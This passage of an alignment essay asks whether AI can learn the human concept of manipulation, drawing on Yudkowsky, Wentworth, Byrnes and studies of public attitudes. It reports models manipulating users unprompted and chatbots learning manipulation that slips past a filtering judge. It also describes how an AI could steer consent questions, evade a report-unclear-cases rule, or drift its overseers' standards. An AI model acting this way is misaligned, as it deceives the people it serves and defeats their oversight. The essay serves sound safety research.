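| Use only what she can see or hear | Allow | Forbid | Allow | Forbid |
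| Use only what gives her reasons | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Use only what she knows about and accepts | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Allow |

To distinguish between these rules, the panel would have to label cases involving photographs and coffee, and then therapy, antidepressants and implants. Its members are most likely to disagree about these cases.

### Would an AI have the human concept?

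An AI could also learn the right concept and not act on it. A con artist usually knows what his victims would call cheating, and uses that knowledge to look honest. If an AI could predict which messages Ana would call manipulative, it might avoid sending them, or it might disguise them.

In a 2024 reply to John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, Yudkowsky questioned whether an AI would have the human concept at all. He expected an advanced AI to share concepts that help to predict the natural world, such as the electron. He expected much larger differences in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like mental effort, so it might instead sort problems by which methods work on them. People tend not to notice that easiness depends on their own minds, because they treat it as a property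 of the problem. Yudkowsky thought that human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. One participant in the discussion listed "appealing" as reflective and "marriage" as not reflective. Another pointed out that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had.

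Tampering seems to be reflective in Yudkowsky's sense. We distinguish convincing Ana from bypassing her judgement partly by knowing what it is like to weigh a reason or to be carried away. An AI without that experience might group influences by how quickly and reliably they change her verdict, and put a good argument in the same group as a drug.

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do, but said it might still have the concept in its model of people. Designers could use the concept there, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective. Yudkowsky had explained corrigibility by asking how an AI that knew it was prone to error would want a second AI it built to behave. Wentworth pointed out that the answer would be a list of ordinary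 behaviours, which someone might be able to describe in another way.

Another participant argued that any AI that predicts people well will represent their values, because treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. The participant said it would even represent the values people would reach after more thought, since these would help it predict them, much as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. A critic objected that what people say they value often differs from what they pursue. The participant replied that a good predictor would represent both, since people's ideas about themselves affect what they do.

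This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to know roughly what people mean by tampering. To predict Ana, it would need to know that she'd be furious if she found out about the euphoriant. But it would need to know at least as well what makes her say yes, so we can't tell from this argument which concept will guide the AI. Yudkowsky doubted that machine learning could reliably make an AI pursue any goal its builders chose, even if the AI had a suitable concept. Wentworth shared that doubt and hoped other methods would work.

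### Is the human concept too confused to teach?

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn somewhat as brains do. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that our idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and not to yours. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own. But Ana's caution has causes, such as her training, her mood and whether she has eaten. The better an AI can predict her, the harder it becomes to say which decisions are her own.

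Byrnes adds that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like the result and "manipulation" if we don't. He doubts that manipulation has a "True Name", a definition precise enough to build into a powerful AI. He compares the concept to the impression that the moon follows us when we walk at night. A NASA engineer has that impression too but doesn't use it to plan a flight, and an advanced AI might keep the human idea of manipulation without using it to plan.

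One reader replied that we can define deception without mentioning free will. On this definition, one party deceives another by telling them something false or incomplete that predictably gives them a false belief, which they then act on in a way that serves the deceiver. This seems right, and it covers a forged graph of the battery test, but not the euphoriant, which can change Ana's verdict without giving her any false belief about the batteries.

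Another reader thought vague edges were tolerable, because people can make the judgement calls and would still get a future they liked. How much vagueness is tolerable depends on how hard the AI searches for exceptions. An assistant that drafts a few reports a week may never encounter the cases its concept gets wrong, but an AI that compares a thousand drafts and picks the one most likely to win approval will find many of them.

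Byrnes also considers an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. He rejects this because he wants AI to explain new and difficult ideas, and it can't do that well without caring whether people understand. An AI teaching Ana to read a wiring diagram has to notice where she is confused and plan how to help. Her new understanding may then change what she wants. One reader proposed a compromise in which the AI may try to influence people's beliefs only in limited ways they have requested. If it had a further concern, it would explain it openly in a note rather than slant its answers.

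### When the teachers change

Learning from people's overall sense of good and bad interactions would avoid the need for a definition. But Byrnes worries that an AI with goals of its own could gradually change the judgements it learns from. Suppose the hospital retrains its AI every three months on what its engineers currently consider acceptable. At first they accept pictures and phrasing that raise their approval of flawed plans by 2 percentage points. Each round, they get used to the last increase and accept another 2 points. After 20 rounds over five years, they would accept a rise of 40 points, even though the AI had followed their current standards at every step. Using only the first year's judgements would avoid this, but it would lock in old standards.

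One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested learning which changes of opinion people themselves trust. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which we can write as

*P*<sub>now</sub>(*A* | *P*<sub>later</sub>(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

In words, if you learn that you will later give *A* a probability of *r*, you should give it that probability now. Suppose Ana learns today that she will be 90% sure the plan is sound after a good night's sleep. She should be 90% sure now. If she learns instead that she will be 90% sure after taking the euphoriant, she should ignore that prediction. The commenter calls a change legitimate if it satisfies the principle, and proposes training a fast AI to predict where a slower, trusted process of changing one's mind would lead. Such an AI would have no reason to manipulate people, because manipulation would spoil the process it is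 trying to predict. The commenter concedes that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and expects the answer to be as complex as human values. The principle applies most naturally to beliefs, and it's less clear what Ana should do if she learns that blackouts will bother her less after therapy.

Another commenter described a proposal from the research group ARC Theory that consults a future Ana for each action the AI could take, one who has lived with the result. The AI may take an action only if these future Anas would approve of it on the whole, including those who lived with a different action. The Ana with an implant may be delighted with it, but the Anas who had an argument, a course or nothing at all would object. If the implant is one of ten equally weighted options, they outvote her nine to one. But if the AI can think of ninety ways to make Ana indifferent to blackouts,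 the indifferent Anas would outvote the others. The result depends on how much weight each option gets, which the commenter lists among the proposal's unsolved difficulties.

### Wanting to deserve approval

A concept can guide someone's behaviour even when nobody is checking. Byrnes gave an everyday example in March 2026. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, feels ashamed and drops the idea. An approval-directed agent is supposed to do the same with its evaluator, judging a plan by what the evaluator would think of it now, before the plan can affect the evaluator.

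Byrnes takes this as evidence that a general intelligence can have such a motive, though he has no plan for building it into an AI. One reader asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval drifted from what is actually good. A real person giving approval can at least see the results.

Byrnes's later post gives another reason for caution. People who become skilled at influencing others usually keep using the skill, and Byrnes notes that they call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI that was proud of never manipulating anyone might likewise come to see its reassuring photographs as good communication.

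### Do people agree about where the line is?

An AI can learn a shared boundary from human judgements only if people roughly agree on where it is. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked 293 Americans about a programme to increase the empathy of a 13-year-old bully. Some read that he would take a pill every day for four weeks, and others that he would play a video game. The descriptions said that both were equally safe and effective. On a scale from 0 (bad idea) to 100 (good idea), people rated the game 42 points higher than the pill.

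The reasons people gave make this weaker evidence for a line between drugs and experience than it first appears. Many of those who read about the game praised its safety, while those who read about the pill often doubted that it was safe, even though both descriptions made the same promise. Part of the gap may therefore reflect suspicion about side effects, and an AI that learned from the ratings alone couldn't distinguish that suspicion from an objection to drugs in principle. About a third of the objections were to using drugs at all. Others were that the programme was superficial and wouldn't deal with the cause of the bullying.

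*What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* reports that Serbian respondents also preferred methods without drugs, but were less open to those methods than Americans were. An AI trained on one country's judgements might therefore learn a boundary that fits another country less well.

Small changes in wording can also change where people draw the line. An earlier study by Lantian and colleagues found that people thought it less moral to revive love for a partner with a pill than with therapy. In *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy*, Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues (2024) gave 288 people in the UK different versions of the pill story. In one version the pill was 100% reliable, and in another it didn't always work and depended partly on the user's mindset and motivation. People approved more of the decision to take the less reliable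 pill and thought the resulting love more authentic. Participants didn't find that story significantly more realistic, so Buyukbabani and colleagues suggest that they liked the room it left for the user's own will. People approved most of a couple who took a pill as part of counselling, though that story was longer and differed in several other ways.

People also disagree about influences that involve no drug. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* reports what people thought of a therapist who secretly plants false memories in obese patients to make them live more healthily. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be to do this to them if they were obese, and the average was 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 7, near the midpoint. But the most common answer was that it would be completely unacceptable, while a sizeable minority thought the opposite. An AI trained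 on the average would learn that the case is borderline, although many people found it clear.

People's judgements also depend on who would be influenced. People in the false-memory study were slightly more willing to accept the treatment for themselves than for others. But Specker and colleagues found that people were about 13 points more willing to require the pill for someone else's child than for their own. If Ana's colleagues decide what the AI may do to her, they might accept things she wouldn't.

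The studies of the bully and the couple compared pills with a game or therapy, not with arguments, nudges or implants. Participants also judged whether a treatment was right for a child or a couple. People might draw the line elsewhere for an engineer whose mistakes could harm patients.

### What current models have learned

AI models have already picked up much of the human concept of manipulation, presumably because they learn from human writing. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained people rated how manipulative 17 conversations were. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model given the same instructions produced ratings that correlated with the human ones at 0.57. Both the people and the model could almost perfectly separate conversations in which a chatbot had been manipulative from those in which it hadn't,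 but they had much more difficulty rating how manipulative a conversation was.

*CogManip* (2026) reports a similar result for 1,680 dialogues, with a correlation of 0.46 between an AI judge and human raters, and treats this as strong evidence that the two are consistent. With so many dialogues, the correlation is certainly not chance, but the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. The human raters also used the scale very differently, some giving scores from 0 to 120, so the researchers first put each rater's scores on a common scale. This is a standard way to compare rankings, but it removes any difference between strict and lenient raters, and that difference matters when deciding where to set the boundary.

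A model that can recognise manipulation may still use it. The chatbot in the Google DeepMind experiments sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to. Newer models have gone further. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to sway a real person without being told to, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency in a simulated test.

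Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers now mention manipulation in the public documents that describe their models or set rules for them. A written rule against getting around people's reason helps because people can read and debate it, but the model still has to learn what the rule covers. To measure manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight tactics in a chatbot's responses, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. How often the chatbot used these tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

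Training can also teach a model to exploit the gaps in a learned concept. In a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described chatbots that had learned to manipulate simulated users. The researchers tried to prevent this by having an AI judge remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped only partly, and some of the remaining manipulation was subtler. Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole, since each fix left the incentive to manipulate in place.

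If a judge catches 90% of manipulative replies, it fails to recognise 100 out of every 1,000. If those 100 earn approval, training makes replies like them more common, so the judge will catch a smaller share next time. A better judge would slow this down, but the hospital would also need to stop rewarding the AI for every yes it gets from Ana.

### Asking Ana

If the AI isn't sure whether Ana would call something tampering, it could ask her. One reader of Byrnes's post recommended telling an obedient AI not to do anything you would consider manipulative, and to report unclear cases so that you can decide them. The reader imagined an AI with a slight fondness for pink ponies. When you ask about its most manipulative behaviour, it admits that it keeps describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look appealing. You can then let it continue or tell it to stop.

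Another reader thought the AI could get around this without lying. It might steer you away from asking, arrange for someone more easily satisfied to ask, or behave so that the honest answer sounded harmless. You might never object, even though you would be appalled if you saw the whole process from outside. The first reader replied that an AI that really wants to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to notice its own manipulation instead of looking for ways around its own detector. They disagree mostly about whether training can produce an AI like that. If it can, asking is a good way to settle the details, but an AI that mainly wants a yes will use the question to try to get one.

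The wording of a question can influence Ana even if the AI means well. Suppose the AI asks whether it may put a picture of the ward at the top of each plan. It could call this "a picture of the ward the plan affects" or "a picture that makes you more likely to approve". Both descriptions are true, but she may accept the first and refuse the second, much as people judged the love pill differently when its description changed. The AI could ask which wording she considers fair, but it would have to word that question too, and the same regress arises when it asks for consent.

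The hospital can measure how much the wording matters by giving each description to a random half of its engineers. If 80% accept "a picture of the ward the plan affects" and 75% accept "a picture that makes you more likely to approve", the AI has learned something about their standards. If the figures are 80% and 25%, it has mostly learned how its own wording affects them, and shouldn't treat either answer as permission. This test works only for wordings that somebody thinks to compare, and it can't detect an influence that affected all the engineers before anyone asked.

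Someone other than the AI should also choose some of the questions. An AI undecided between "what Ana would approve" and "whatever gets Ana's yes" could learn a lot by asking her about drugs given secretly. But an AI that had already settled on the second wouldn't see the euphoriant as an unclear case, so it would have no reason to ask.
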